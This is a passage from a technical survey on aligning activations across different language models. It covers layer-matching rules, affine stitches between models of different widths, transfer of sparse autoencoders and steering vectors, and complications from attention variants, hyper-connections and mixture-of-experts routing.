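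Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers, aiming to merge two networks into one. No study appears to have compared an order-preserving path with the simpler rules on unrelated language models. This comparison would take little work because affinity matrices for many models already exist.

The closest test on language models is in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025), which constrains all the matches jointly but does not require them to follow layer order. A layer can spread its weight over several layers of the other model, but every layer within a model must send or receive the same total weight. Under this constraint, the method minimises the total mismatch between matched layers, measured neuron by neuron. On Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, the resulting matches ran along the diagonal,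 whereas choosing the best match for each layer separately gave noisier patterns.

The equal weights make this diagonal harder to interpret. When every layer has equal weight, only one in-order matching is possible, and it follows equal relative depth. In the toy case, A1 would give two thirds of its weight to B1 and one third to B2. The method can show that layers match in order, but it can't show the bend that Wolfram and Schein found in the middle layers.

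Predictions on held-out data also gave only modest support for the particular layer matches. Shah and Khosla predicted one model's activations from the other's and measured the correlation with the true values. Their method scored between 0.383 and 0.558 on six pairs of models. Randomly reassigning the layer weights lowered the score by only 0.009 to 0.048, and in four of the six pairs the random assignment scored higher than matching each layer separately to its best counterpart. Much of the method's advantage may therefore come from combining several layers.

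### Using several layers at once

A researcher can also avoid choosing a single layer. Yun and colleagues find the layer at equal relative depth and add the layers four below and four above it. With the sender's depth $L_S$ and the receiver's depth $L_R$, receiver layer $\ell$ draws on

$$\pi(\ell)=1+\mathrm{round}\left((\ell-1)\frac{L_S-1}{L_R-1}\right),\qquad \{\pi(\ell)-4,\;\pi(\ell),\;\pi(\ell)+4\}$$

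For a 32-layer sender and a 42-layer receiver, layer 20 of the receiver draws on layers 11, 15 and 19 of the sender. The method replaces sender layer numbers below 1 with 1 and those above 32 with 32, so receiver layer 1 draws on sender layers 1, 1 and 5. It then concatenates the three vectors, which triples the number of weights in the map.

Three sender layers predicted the receiver's keys and values better than one, and also did better in tests of cache transfer. Using three protects against choosing a slightly wrong layer, but the better fit doesn't show that the matching content is spread over several layers, because a map can fit better just because it has more inputs. Using three layers from a distant part of the sender would be a useful control.

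Sudakov and colleagues learn the weights of the layers from data. Their network, MATCHA, has a trainable query vector for every target layer and computes a key vector from the activation at every source layer. The match between query and key determines how much each source layer contributes:

$$\alpha=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $Q$ holds the queries, $K$ holds the keys, and $d$ is their dimension. The softmax makes each target layer's weights positive, with a sum of 1. The network uses these weights to mix the source layers, then translates the mixture with one map shared by all layers. Because the keys depend on the input, the layer correspondence can change from one prompt to the next.

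The researchers trained the network on last-token activations from a set of 1,030 conversations, for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They then replaced only the layer weights with those of simpler rules. R@1, one of their nearest-neighbour retrieval scores, came out as follows (higher is better):

| Layer rule | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
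|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from the last layer | 0.716 | 0.759 | not applicable |
| Equal relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Weights from CKA | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |
| Learned weights | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |

The two formulas are almost tied on this score, although equal relative depth did better on another retrieval score for larger-to-smaller pairs (0.918 against 0.874). Learned weights are clearly better than both. Restricting the learned map to one or a few source layers lowered every retrieval score.

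The poor result for CKA is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sudakov and colleagues applied a softmax to the CKA scores instead of taking the layer with the highest one. Unless the scores are rescaled first, a layer with a CKA of 0.95 gets only 1.22 times the weight of a layer with 0.75, so the rule may have averaged over nearly all of the source model's layers.

The map can also matter more than the layer rule. Command-V uses equal relative depth but fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers. It scored 0.541 for models of similar size, while the shared map scored 0.727 with the same layer pairs. The separate regressions probably had too little data, since there were only about a thousand training examples and the activations had more than a thousand dimensions.

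### A crosscoder that reads every layer

Lindsey and colleagues developed a crosscoder that takes in activations from many layers and has a separate encoder and decoder for each. It adds up the encoders' outputs to get one list of feature strengths:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{l} W^{l}_{enc}\,a^{l}+b\right)$$

Here $a^l$ is the activation at layer $l$, $W^l_{enc}$ is that layer's encoder, $b$ is a constant, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. To compare two models, the sum would run over the layers of both. The researcher could then find the layer where each feature is strongest in each model, without pairing layers beforehand. A feature whose decoder vector is longest at layer 10 of Model A and layer 20 of Model B would link those layers, and other features could link different ones.

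Lindsey and colleagues tested the many-layer crosscoder on a single 18-layer model, so its use for matching layers between models is still a proposal. Most features were strongest at one layer and weakened on both sides, often so gradually that they were present in most layers. Their peaks may therefore be as flat as those of similarity scores. A feature's direction also drifted from layer to layer, but the crosscoder can handle this because it identifies a feature by the texts that activate it.

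A crosscoder for all 18 layers of a model takes as much computation to train as 18 sparse autoencoders that each have the same number of features as the crosscoder. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as separate autoencoders to reach the same loss. A crosscoder for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would read 74 layers instead of 2, and would need roughly 37 times as many weights for the same number of features. Limiting each feature to a window of layers did not help much, because the loss rose steadily as the window shrank and no window size offered a clearly better tradeoff.

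### Testing a chosen layer

Chen and colleagues measured how well models work when joined at their chosen layers, but left the sensitivity to that choice for future work. A test of any rule could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the layer pair using one set of documents, and do not change it afterwards.
2. Keep the receiving layer fixed. Train the same type of map to it from the chosen sending layer, from the layers one, two and four steps away on either side, and from one distant layer. Use the same training data for all of them.
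3. Compare the prediction errors on new documents. Resample whole documents to see how often the chosen layer wins, since tokens from one document are not independent.
4. Replace the receiving model's activation with each translated one, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the next-token probabilities move from the originals. Include the average activation and a translation from the wrong text as controls.
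5. Change one fact in the sending model's text, such as "1989" to "1979", and add the translated difference to the receiving model's activation. Check whether its predictions change as they do when it reads the altered text itself.

Varying the receiving layer instead would confound the comparison, because activations usually grow with depth, so raw errors would grow too, and because a replacement near the end leaves fewer layers for the disturbance to pass through.

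The interventions are necessary because a small prediction error does not guarantee that the receiving model can use the result. Yun and colleagues compared their cache-transfer method with one that selects eight sender layers by how well they predict the receiver's keys and values. The other method had a lower reconstruction error but distorted the receiver's attention more. If the neighbouring layers do as well as the chosen one on both the held-out text and the interventions, the researcher should report the whole range of suitable layers.

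## Mapping between different widths and scales

After pairing tokens and layers, a researcher still has to map between vectors that differ in width and often in scale. A stitch can map in either direction, but one from a narrow model to a wide model can reach only part of the wide model's space.

### What a narrower model can reach

In the toy case, Model A has a width of 3 and Model B a width of 5. Call the three rows of the stitch's matrix $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. The stitch turns Model A's activation $(a_1, a_2, a_3)$ into

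$$h_A P + b = a_1 r_1 + a_2 r_2 + a_3 r_3 + b$$

The output is always $b$ plus a weighted sum of these three rows, so all the outputs lie in a slice of Model B's space with at most three dimensions. In general, the rank of $P$ (the number of independent directions in its output) cannot exceed the smaller of the two widths, however much data the researcher trains on.

The cost depends on how Model B's activations are spread out. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be their variances along their main directions. Even the best possible slice leaves out at least this share of the variance:

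$$\frac{\sum_{i>d_A}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

The minimum loss is 5 per cent if Model B's five variances are 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1, and 40 per cent if they are all equal. The two smallest Pythia models have widths of 512 and 768, so a linear map from the smaller to the larger cannot reproduce a third of the larger model's dimensions. Those dimensions may hold little variance, but later layers could still depend on them.

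A stitch from Model B to Model A can reach every point in Model A's space, but it has to discard two dimensions of Model B's. Combining several layers of the narrow model raises the map's maximum rank. Yun and colleagues concatenate three sender layers, which allows up to three times the rank.

### Two stitches trained together

Chen and colleagues train an upward stitch $T_\uparrow$ and a downward stitch $T_\downarrow$ at the same time. For each token, the loss is

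$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(h_A),\,h_B)+\mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(h_B),\,h_A)\\ &+\alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)),\,h_A)+\alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),\,h_B)\end{aligned}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms reward accurate translation. The last two are the inversion penalty, which rewards getting the original vector back after a round trip. The researchers tried several values of $\alpha$ and settled on 1. They could have trained on next-token predictions instead, but that would have meant computing gradients through the later layers of both models.

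The training data was 180,000 OpenWebText samples of up to 512 tokens each, or 128 for Gemma to save computation. The researchers left out special tokens and tested on the next 1,000 samples. To test a single stitch, they ran the early layers of one model, translated the activations, and ran the remaining layers of the other model. For a round trip, they translated the activations into the other model's space and back, then ran the remaining layers of the first model. The table gives the next-token losses, where lower is better.

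| | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma-2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Large model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Small to large | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Large to small | 4.21 | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Small to large to small | 3.62 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Large to small to large | 3.29 | 2.81 | 2.66 |

Mapping up raised the loss by 11 to 39 per cent compared with the large model alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a bottleneck in the smaller model. That explanation fits the GPT-2 result, where the hybrid performed about as well as the small model. The Pythia and Gemma hybrids did worse than either parent model, so the stitch must also have lost information that the small model had, or passed it on in a form that the large model could not use.

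The round trip from the small model is almost lossless, but this is weak evidence that the two models have similar representations. Suppose the upward stitch turns (2, 5, 1) into (2, 5, 1, 0, 0) and the downward stitch drops the two zeros. The round trip is perfect even if Model B never produces a vector like (2, 5, 1, 0, 0). The 3 × 3 product $P_\uparrow P_\downarrow$ can be the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged, but $P_\downarrow P_\uparrow$ cannot be the identity because it is 5 × 5 and has a rank of at most 3.

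The round trip from the large model is more informative because it ends with the same upward stitch as the small-to-large hybrid, so its results lie in the same affine subspace of the large model's space. For Pythia, the round trip raised the loss by 0.15, to 3.29, while the small-to-large hybrid raised it by 0.85. The rank limit can therefore explain at most 0.15 of the 0.85 increase. It can explain at most 0.04 of 0.31 for GPT-2 and 0.30 of 0.92 for Gemma. Most of the increase comes from information that the small model's activations lack or that an affine map cannot extract from them.

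These conditions were favourable because the models in each pair belong to the same family and share a tokenizer, so every token had an exact counterpart. Chen and colleagues leave stitching between families to future work.

### Moving a sparse autoencoder through the stitch

A researcher who has a sparse autoencoder for the small model can use the two stitches to build one for the large model without training it. Let $W_e$ and $b_e$ be the encoder's weights and constants, $W_d$ and $b_d$ the decoder's, and $\sigma$ the function that leaves only a few features active. The procedure has four steps:

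1. Translate the large model's activation down: $h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$.
2. Compute the feature strengths: $f=\sigma\big((h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow)W_e + b_e\big)$.
3. Rebuild the small model's activation: $f W_d + b_d$.
4. Translate the result up: $(f W_d + b_d)P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow$.

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$f=\sigma\big(h_B[P_\downarrow W_e]+[b_\downarrow W_e+b_e]\big),\qquad \hat h_B=f[W_dP_\uparrow]+[b_dP_\uparrow+b_\uparrow]$$

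This has the form of an ordinary sparse autoencoder for the large model, with its new weights and constants in square brackets. The algebra works because everything outside $\sigma$ is affine. Chen and colleagues could not easily transfer some published GPT-2 autoencoders this way, because those normalise each activation first. The rank limit still applies. With eight features in the toy case, the new encoder is 5 × 8 and the new decoder is 8 × 5, but both have a rank of at most 3.

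The transferred autoencoders left much more variance unexplained in the large model than the originals did in the small one. Replacing activations with their reconstructions also raised the next-token loss more.

| Pair | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, transferred | Added loss, original | Added loss, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
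| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The transferred autoencoder is more useful as a starting point for training. On the larger Pythia model, starting from it took 30 to 50 per cent less computation to reach about 90 per cent explained variance than starting from random weights. This figure includes the stitch, which takes about 1 per cent of the computation of a full training run, but not the small model's autoencoder, which at full length takes about two thirds as much computation as the large model's. The method therefore saves computation only if the researcher already has the small autoencoder or wants one anyway. With small dictionaries, the stitch can take more computation than it saves.

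Chen and colleagues also looked at which features transfer. They rewrote sentences to keep the structure but change the meaning, then checked which features stayed active. Features tied to structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features tied to meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. A stitch can therefore have a good average score even if it barely carries over some group of concepts.

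### Steering vectors transfer unevenly

A steering vector $v$ is a difference between activations, so the stitch's constant cancels out when $v$ is moved from the small model to the large one: $T_\uparrow(h+v)-T_\uparrow(h)=vP_\uparrow$. A probe turns an activation into a score. Using the small model's probe on the large model therefore requires the stitch in the opposite direction, to translate the large model's activation down before the probe scores it.

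Chen and colleagues tested steering by trying to make Gemma models answer English prompts in 20 other languages. Each steering vector was the average activation on text in the target language minus the average activation on English text. The table shows the percentage of answers in the target language for five of these languages.

| Language | 2B model, own vector | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
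|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 85 | 83 |
| Swedish | 69 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 55 | 0 |
| French | 83 | 9 | 69 |

German transferred almost perfectly and Greek almost not at all, although both models respond well to their own Greek vectors. For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the transferred vector worked far better than the 9B model's own vector. The paper also reports the ratio of transferred to native performance, capped at 1. French scores as a complete success on this measure, but mostly because the native vector worked so badly.

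Transfer was better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText. One explanation is that the two models represent rare languages differently. Another is that the stitch, trained on mostly English text, never learned to translate the relevant directions. Retraining it on text with equal amounts of each language would help distinguish between these explanations.

Steering vectors for instructions about format transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect the choice of token is the cause. They computed these vectors at the end of a chat prompt, near template markers that were absent from the stitch's training data.

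### Putting two models on one scale

An ordinary least-squares stitch adjusts to any scale. If Model A's vectors double in length, halving the entries of $P$ gives the same translation. Scale matters when a loss sums errors from both models, as a crosscoder's does. Scale also affects Chen and colleagues' stitches, which they trained on unnormalised activations, because the inversion penalty links the two stitches.

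Activation scale can differ by a factor of thousands between models. The residual-stream vectors in Sadeghi and Becker's *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) had a typical length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. If a crosscoder made the same percentage error on Llama and Gemma, its squared error would be 16 million times as large on Gemma.

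Jiralerspong and Bricken avoid this by multiplying each model's activations by a constant that gives both sets the same median length, about 59 for widths of 4,096 and 2,880. A vector of that length has an average squared entry of 0.85 in the wider model and 1.21 in the narrower one, so individual entries stay close to 1 in size. With a common length, both models contribute equally to the total error at the same percentage error, whereas scaling each model to the square root of its own width would make both averages exactly 1 but make the wider model contribute 42 per cent more.

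Scaling each model's activations by a single constant doesn't change the relative lengths of that model's vectors, so a vector ten times the median length stays that way. At the same percentage error, its squared error is 100 times that of a typical vector. Jiralerspong and Bricken train on batches of 2,048 pairs. If 20 vectors in a batch were this long, they would account for about half of that model's error, and the crosscoder would use much of its capacity to reconstruct 1 per cent of the data.

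Masking out vectors longer than twice the batch median solves that problem, but it also discards whatever those vectors contain. Many of the very long vectors in Qwen occur at the first token, and some of what models do there has a function. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that makes an attention head focus on the start-of-text token, which effectively switches the head off. The feature kept this role after they transferred it to GPT-2 medium. A crosscoder trained with masking is unlikely to find differences between models that appear only in very long vectors.

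The rule can also affect one model more than the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed it particularly for Qwen, so it may remove Qwen-specific features, which model diffing is meant to find. They don't say whether excluding one model's vector also excludes its partner from the other model. If it doesn't, the crosscoder learns from only one model at that position. Reporting the share of excluded vectors for each model and token position would show how serious this is.

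### What a good fit shows

Researchers use several kinds of map, and a good fit means something different for each.

| Map | Restriction | What a good fit on new text shows |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Rotates or reflects, and may rescale everything equally | The two sets of activations have similar distances and angles |
| Affine | Any matrix plus a constant | One set linearly predicts the other, perhaps from weak directions that the map amplifies |
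| Regularized affine | As above, with a penalty on large weights or a limit on directions | The prediction does not depend on extreme amplification |
| Nonlinear | Depends on the size of the network | One set predicts the other, but the map may do some of the computation itself |

An orthogonal map can place a narrow space inside a wider one without changing any distances, but in the opposite direction it has to drop some dimensions. An affine map from Model A's three dimensions to Model B's five can only reach a flat slice of Model B's space. A nonlinear map can produce a curved surface that extends through all five dimensions, but if the map is smooth, that surface still has at most three dimensions.

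Regularization matters when there are few examples for each weight. Sadeghi and Becker fit maps between models with several thousand dimensions from 12,800 texts, using ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_x \lVert h_B(x)-Mh_A(x)-b\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert M\rVert_F^2$$

A larger $\alpha$ keeps the weights in $M$ smaller. Because the penalty applies to the weights, its effect depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker choose $\alpha$ using separate texts. *PRISM* (2026) restricts the map further when mapping from a small model to a larger one in the same family. It keeps only the directions in which each model's activations vary most, fits a ridge regression between them, and converts the result back to the larger model's full width. The number of directions kept also limits the map's rank.

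Orthogonal maps move probes between models surprisingly well. Sadeghi and Becker moved truthfulness and sentiment probes between every ordered pair of their three models. The orthogonal map did about as well as ridge regression in 10 of 12 cases and clearly worse in the other two, both of which moved a sentiment probe into Gemma. They did not test orthogonal maps for steering. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* does, fitting the maps on some concepts and steering with others. Its vectors come from Jacobians, which describe how small internal changes affect a model's output, so the results may not hold for ordinary activations.

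The evidence for nonlinear maps is harder to interpret. Sudakov and colleagues' network, which adds a small nonlinear block after its linear map, translated activations better than separate linear regressions. But it also shares its map across layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the nonlinear block. A general-purpose network that took in all the layers at once did worse than every other version they tried, so extra flexibility alone did not help with only about a thousand training conversations.

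### Maps between model families

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues studied transfer between models in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). According to Sudakov and colleagues, Oozeer's team built a map between a single pair of layers and judged it by its effect on behaviour. One such test replaces the receiving model's activation with the translated one and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. Sadeghi and Becker place the study among work that uses affine maps and autoencoders to transfer steering vectors across model sizes and families.

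Sudakov and colleagues compare models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They use only the last token of each prompt because no other position has access to the whole prompt. Learning the layer weights helped most when the two models came from different families, and pairs involving Gemma consistently did worse than the others.

Better translation only modestly improved the transfer of probes that detect hallucinated answers. Sudakov and colleagues scored the transferred probes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between models of similar size, the probes scored 0.683 with learned layer weights and 0.646 with equal relative depth. From larger to smaller models, they scored 0.658 and 0.654, a difference within the variation between training runs. The two methods differed much more in R@1, the paper's retrieval score, for the same model pairs.

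Sadeghi and Becker also use only the last token of each text. They chose one layer per model in advance, a little under halfway through the network (layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen, and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma, counting from zero). They fitted the maps on Wikipedia text with no concept labels, then used them to transfer probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between models.

The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. The transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 cases. These percentages are not fully comparable, because the probe score has a ceiling that makes losses look smaller. On a scale without the ceiling, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent, and steering did worse in 9 of 12 cases. All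 12 cases come from the same three models, so they are not independent tests.

Neither kind of success requires the map to translate the whole activation accurately. The maps explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance on new Wikipedia text, but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A probe needs the map to preserve only one direction. From Llama to Qwen, the map explained 16 per cent of the variance on the truthfulness texts, yet the probe kept 81 per cent of its performance. A transferred steering vector can work even without matching the target model's own direction. Two sentiment vectors moved into Gemma had nothing in common with the direction of Gemma's own vector, but had about 70 per cent of its effect.

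Comparisons within one family also show that a direction transfers better than a whole activation. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) found that affine maps can carry steering vectors from small models to large ones. *VERS* (2026) moved a steering direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to larger Qwen3 models, and the direction shortened their reasoning at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters. The study also used the small model's tools to describe activations in words and rebuild them from the descriptions. The rebuilt activations kept 63 per cent of the variance in the small model, but 33 to 39 per cent in two larger ones.

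A failed transfer can also mislead, because the second model may have a counterpart that the map missed. Jiralerspong and Bricken use a linear stitch between Llama and Qwen to check whether a crosscoder feature belongs to only one model. They steer one model with the feature and the other with its translation, and a third language model rates how similar the effects are. They treat completely different effects as strong evidence that the feature is exclusive. By that standard, Greek would be exclusive to the smaller Gemma model, since its Greek vector barely worked in the larger one. But the larger model has its own Greek direction, which works 87 per cent of the time and which the stitch missed. Deriving a steering vector for the same behaviour directly in the second model would help to rule out a missed counterpart.

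## Differences in attention, recurrence and expert routing

The residual stream is the safest place to compare activations because most architectures have one. Other sites change or disappear when models differ in attention, recurrence or expert routing.

### Attention heads, caches and recurrent states

Standard attention has several heads. Each head computes a query at the current token, compares it with the keys of the tokens so far, and averages their values with weights that depend on the comparison. Other designs change the comparison sites as follows:

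| Design | Residual stream | Attention heads | Cached vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | One, as usual | Several query heads for each key-value head | Fewer per token |
| Latent attention | One, as usual | All heads get keys and values from one short vector | The short vector, in arbitrary coordinates |
| Sliding-window attention | One, but early layers cover less text | As usual, with a shorter reach | Recent tokens only |
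| Linear attention | One, as usual | Outputs but no softmax weights | One matrix per head for the whole text |
| State-space model | One, as usual | None | One fixed-size state for the whole text |
| Hyper-connections | Several in parallel | As usual | As usual |

In grouped-query attention, several query heads use the same keys and values. With 32 query heads and eight key-value heads, every stored key serves four queries, so it has no single counterpart in a model with 32 of each. Latent attention stores one short vector $c$ per token and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get the keys and values for all heads. For any invertible matrix $R$,

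$$cW=(cR)(R^{-1}W)$$

so a model that stored $cR$ instead would make the same predictions. The entries of $c$ therefore have no fixed meaning that could carry over to another model.

A sliding-window layer attends only to the last $w$ tokens. Stacking layers extends this reach, but after $l$ such layers an activation still depends on at most $l(w-1)+1$ tokens, which is 509 tokens for four layers with a window of 128. If the other model uses full attention, two activations at a shared boundary deep in a long document may therefore reflect different amounts of text. In models that mix the two layer types, this problem disappears after the first full-attention layer.

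Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the sum over earlier tokens collapses into one matrix:

$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}(q_t\cdot k_i)\,v_i=q_tS_t,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t^{T}v_t$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value, written as rows, and $o$ is the head's output. At "1989" in the toy sentence, a standard attention head in Model A holds five keys and five values, while a linear attention head holds only $S$, the sum of five products. In general, no map can recover the five key-value pairs from this sum. The attention output is a better site for alignment because, after the final projection, it has the same width as the residual stream in every attention design.

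A state-space model such as Mamba carries a fixed-size state from token to token. Each of its blocks replaces both the attention and the MLP of a transformer layer, so it has no activation site between the two, but each block still adds its output to a residual stream.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open mixture-of-experts models with an unusual cache, which merges the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. Each merged entry serves as both key and value for all the query heads. Some layers merge far more tokens into each entry than others, and a separate branch keeps unmerged entries for a small window of recent tokens.

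Suppose both toy models merged every two tokens. Model A's entries would end after "Protests", "in" and the full stop. Model B's would end after "Protests", "in" and "1989", with the full stop left over. The third entries would end at different points, even though both models have tokens ending at "1989" and at the full stop. Comparing merged caches therefore requires the merged blocks, as well as the tokens, to end at the same points.

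### Models with several residual streams

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with $n$ parallel ones. If $X_l$ has one row per stream, the update is

$$X_{l+1}=B_lX_l+C_l\,F_l(A_lX_l)$$

where $F_l$ is an attention or MLP component. $A_l$ sets how much it reads from each stream, $C_l$ sets how much of its output goes to each stream, and $B_l$ mixes the streams. All three depend partly on the token. *mHC* (2025) found that unrestricted mixing makes training unstable, and fixed this by requiring the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. *DeepSeek-V4* uses this version. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, mention two other 2026 designs with four streams, Hy4-preview and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which simplify or replace parts of it.

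The numbering of the streams is arbitrary. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) shows that relabelling the streams, along with the weights that connect them, leaves the computation unchanged. Four streams can therefore be numbered in 24 equivalent ways, and there is no reason to pair stream 2 of one model with stream 2 of another.

One alternative is to concatenate the streams, which keeps all the information but gives 16,384 numbers per token in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model. Another is to use the component's input, $A_lX_l$, which has the usual width and does not depend on the numbering. However, it leaves out whatever that component does not read. A third option follows from the constraint on $B_l$. Because its columns sum to 1, mixing does not change the total over all streams, so

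$$\mathbf{1}^{T}X_{l+1}=\mathbf{1}^{T}X_l+(\mathbf{1}^{T}C_l)\,F_l(A_lX_l)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The total behaves like an ordinary residual stream to which each component adds a multiple of its output. This makes it a natural first choice for a stitch to a single-stream model.

The total discards differences between the streams, and these can be large. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.404 between streams after the first layer. If the four streams had equal lengths, the total would capture (1 + 3 × 0.404)/4, or about 55 per cent, of their combined squared length. The rest would lie in differences between the streams, which later layers can still read.

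Using a single stream is riskier because a typical component in DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads mainly from about two of the four streams, and the main streams change with depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominate 32 of the 44 reading sites in layers 0 to 21, while streams 2 and 3 dominate 36 of the 42 in the later layers. Following one stream through the whole model would miss much of what the layers use. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the two largest reading or writing weights for each token, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 12 to 14 per cent.

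In the smaller four-stream models that Alimaskina and colleagues trained, however, one stream provided most of the input to each block and received most of its output. They also trained a crosscoder on all four streams at once and assigned each feature to the stream where its decoder vector was longest. From layer 4 onwards, most features belonged to the same dominant stream. A researcher could reasonably use only that stream in such a model, but should first check that it dominates.

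Streams with similar activations are not necessarily interchangeable. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) removed pairs of streams from a model with 781 million parameters, then restored one stream at a time. Streams 1 and 3 had fairly similar activations, but after both were removed, restoring stream 3 undid 82 per cent of the change in the model's predictions, while restoring stream 1 undid 67 per cent. They also point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream.

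Matching streams by number makes more sense when the design gives them distinct roles. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) separates token-derived computations from context-dependent ones. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains different streams on different objectives. If two separately trained models assigned roles in the same way, streams with the same number would at least have the same intended purpose.

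### Which expert goes with which

The notation of Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, shows three possible comparison sites in a mixture-of-experts layer:

$$h=u+\sum_{i\in\text{top-}k}g_i\,E_i(u)$$

Here $u$ is the residual stream entering the experts, $E_i(u)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is the weight the router gives it. The sum runs over the $k$ experts the router chose for this token. One can compare the residual stream $h$, the combined expert output (the sum), or the individual experts.

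Expert numbers are arbitrary, since swapping two experts along with their router weights changes nothing. Suppose the two toy models have two experts each and send every token to one of them:

| Text ends at | Expert used in Model A | Expert used in Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Protests | 1 | 2 |
| began | 1 | 2 |
| in | 2 | 2 |
| 1989 | 2 | 1 |
| full stop | 2 | 1 |

Pairing experts by number leaves one row, "in", the only place where both models use the same-numbered expert. Matching experts that tend to process the same tokens works better. It pairs Model A's expert 1 with Model B's expert 2, and Model A's expert 2 with Model B's expert 1, which gives four rows. The row for "in" drops out because the two models send it to experts that are not paired. The combined output and the residual stream exist at all five boundaries.

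Experts in two models may process the same tokens but split the computation differently. Suppose each model has two active experts, each with a weight of 0.5. Model A's experts output (4, 0) and (0, 2), while Model B's both output (2, 1). The combined output is (2, 1) in both models, but neither of Model A's experts has a counterpart in Model B.

Different expert counts make matching harder. If Model A had eight experts and used two per token, and Model B had 64 and used eight, there would be 512 possible pairs of experts. If the models' routing were unrelated, both experts in a given pair would be active on only about 3 per cent of tokens (2/8 × 8/64). One-to-one matching would also leave 56 of Model B's experts without a partner, even if several of them together did the work of one expert in Model A.

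The combined output avoids these problems and has a natural counterpart in a dense model (one without experts), the MLP output. It also shows differences that can be hard to see in the residual stream. Suppose the stream entering the experts is (20, 10) in both models, and the experts add (2, 1) in one and (−2, −1) in the other. The resulting streams, (22, 11) and (18, 9), have a cosine similarity of 1, although the experts' outputs point in opposite directions. The combined output is therefore better for comparing what one layer contributes. For comparing everything the models have computed so far, the residual stream is better, as in Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of GPT-OSS with a dense model.

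The layers in *DeepSeek-V4* have shared experts that process every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and the combined output has to include both. In the first few layers, a fixed function of the token's ID determines the experts, so routing there does not depend on context. The IDs also have no counterparts in a model with a different tokenizer.

Per-expert comparison is easiest between a model and its fine-tune, because the expert numbering carries over. Islam and colleagues fine-tuned three mixture-of-experts models to follow user preferences and trained crosscoders on the residual streams from before and after fine-tuning. For each feature found mainly in the fine-tuned model, they scored its link to an expert as how often the router chose that expert when the feature was active, minus how often it did so when the feature was inactive. If the router chose an expert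 for 60 per cent of tokens with the feature and 10 per cent of those without, the score would be 0.5.

The same score might help match experts in unrelated models. Two experts would correspond if the same crosscoder features raised the selection rates of both. Islam and colleagues did not try this, and it would work only if the crosscoder had found features that the models actually share.

### A crosscoder for a dense model and a mixture of experts

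Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, looked for such common features in two small five-layer models, one dense and one a mixture of experts. The models had the same number of active parameters (those used for any one token) and were trained from scratch on the same set of about a billion tokens, divided equally between arXiv papers, code and simple English stories. The researchers trained crosscoders on the outputs of the third layer, but they don't specify whether this means the residual stream or only what the layer adds to it.

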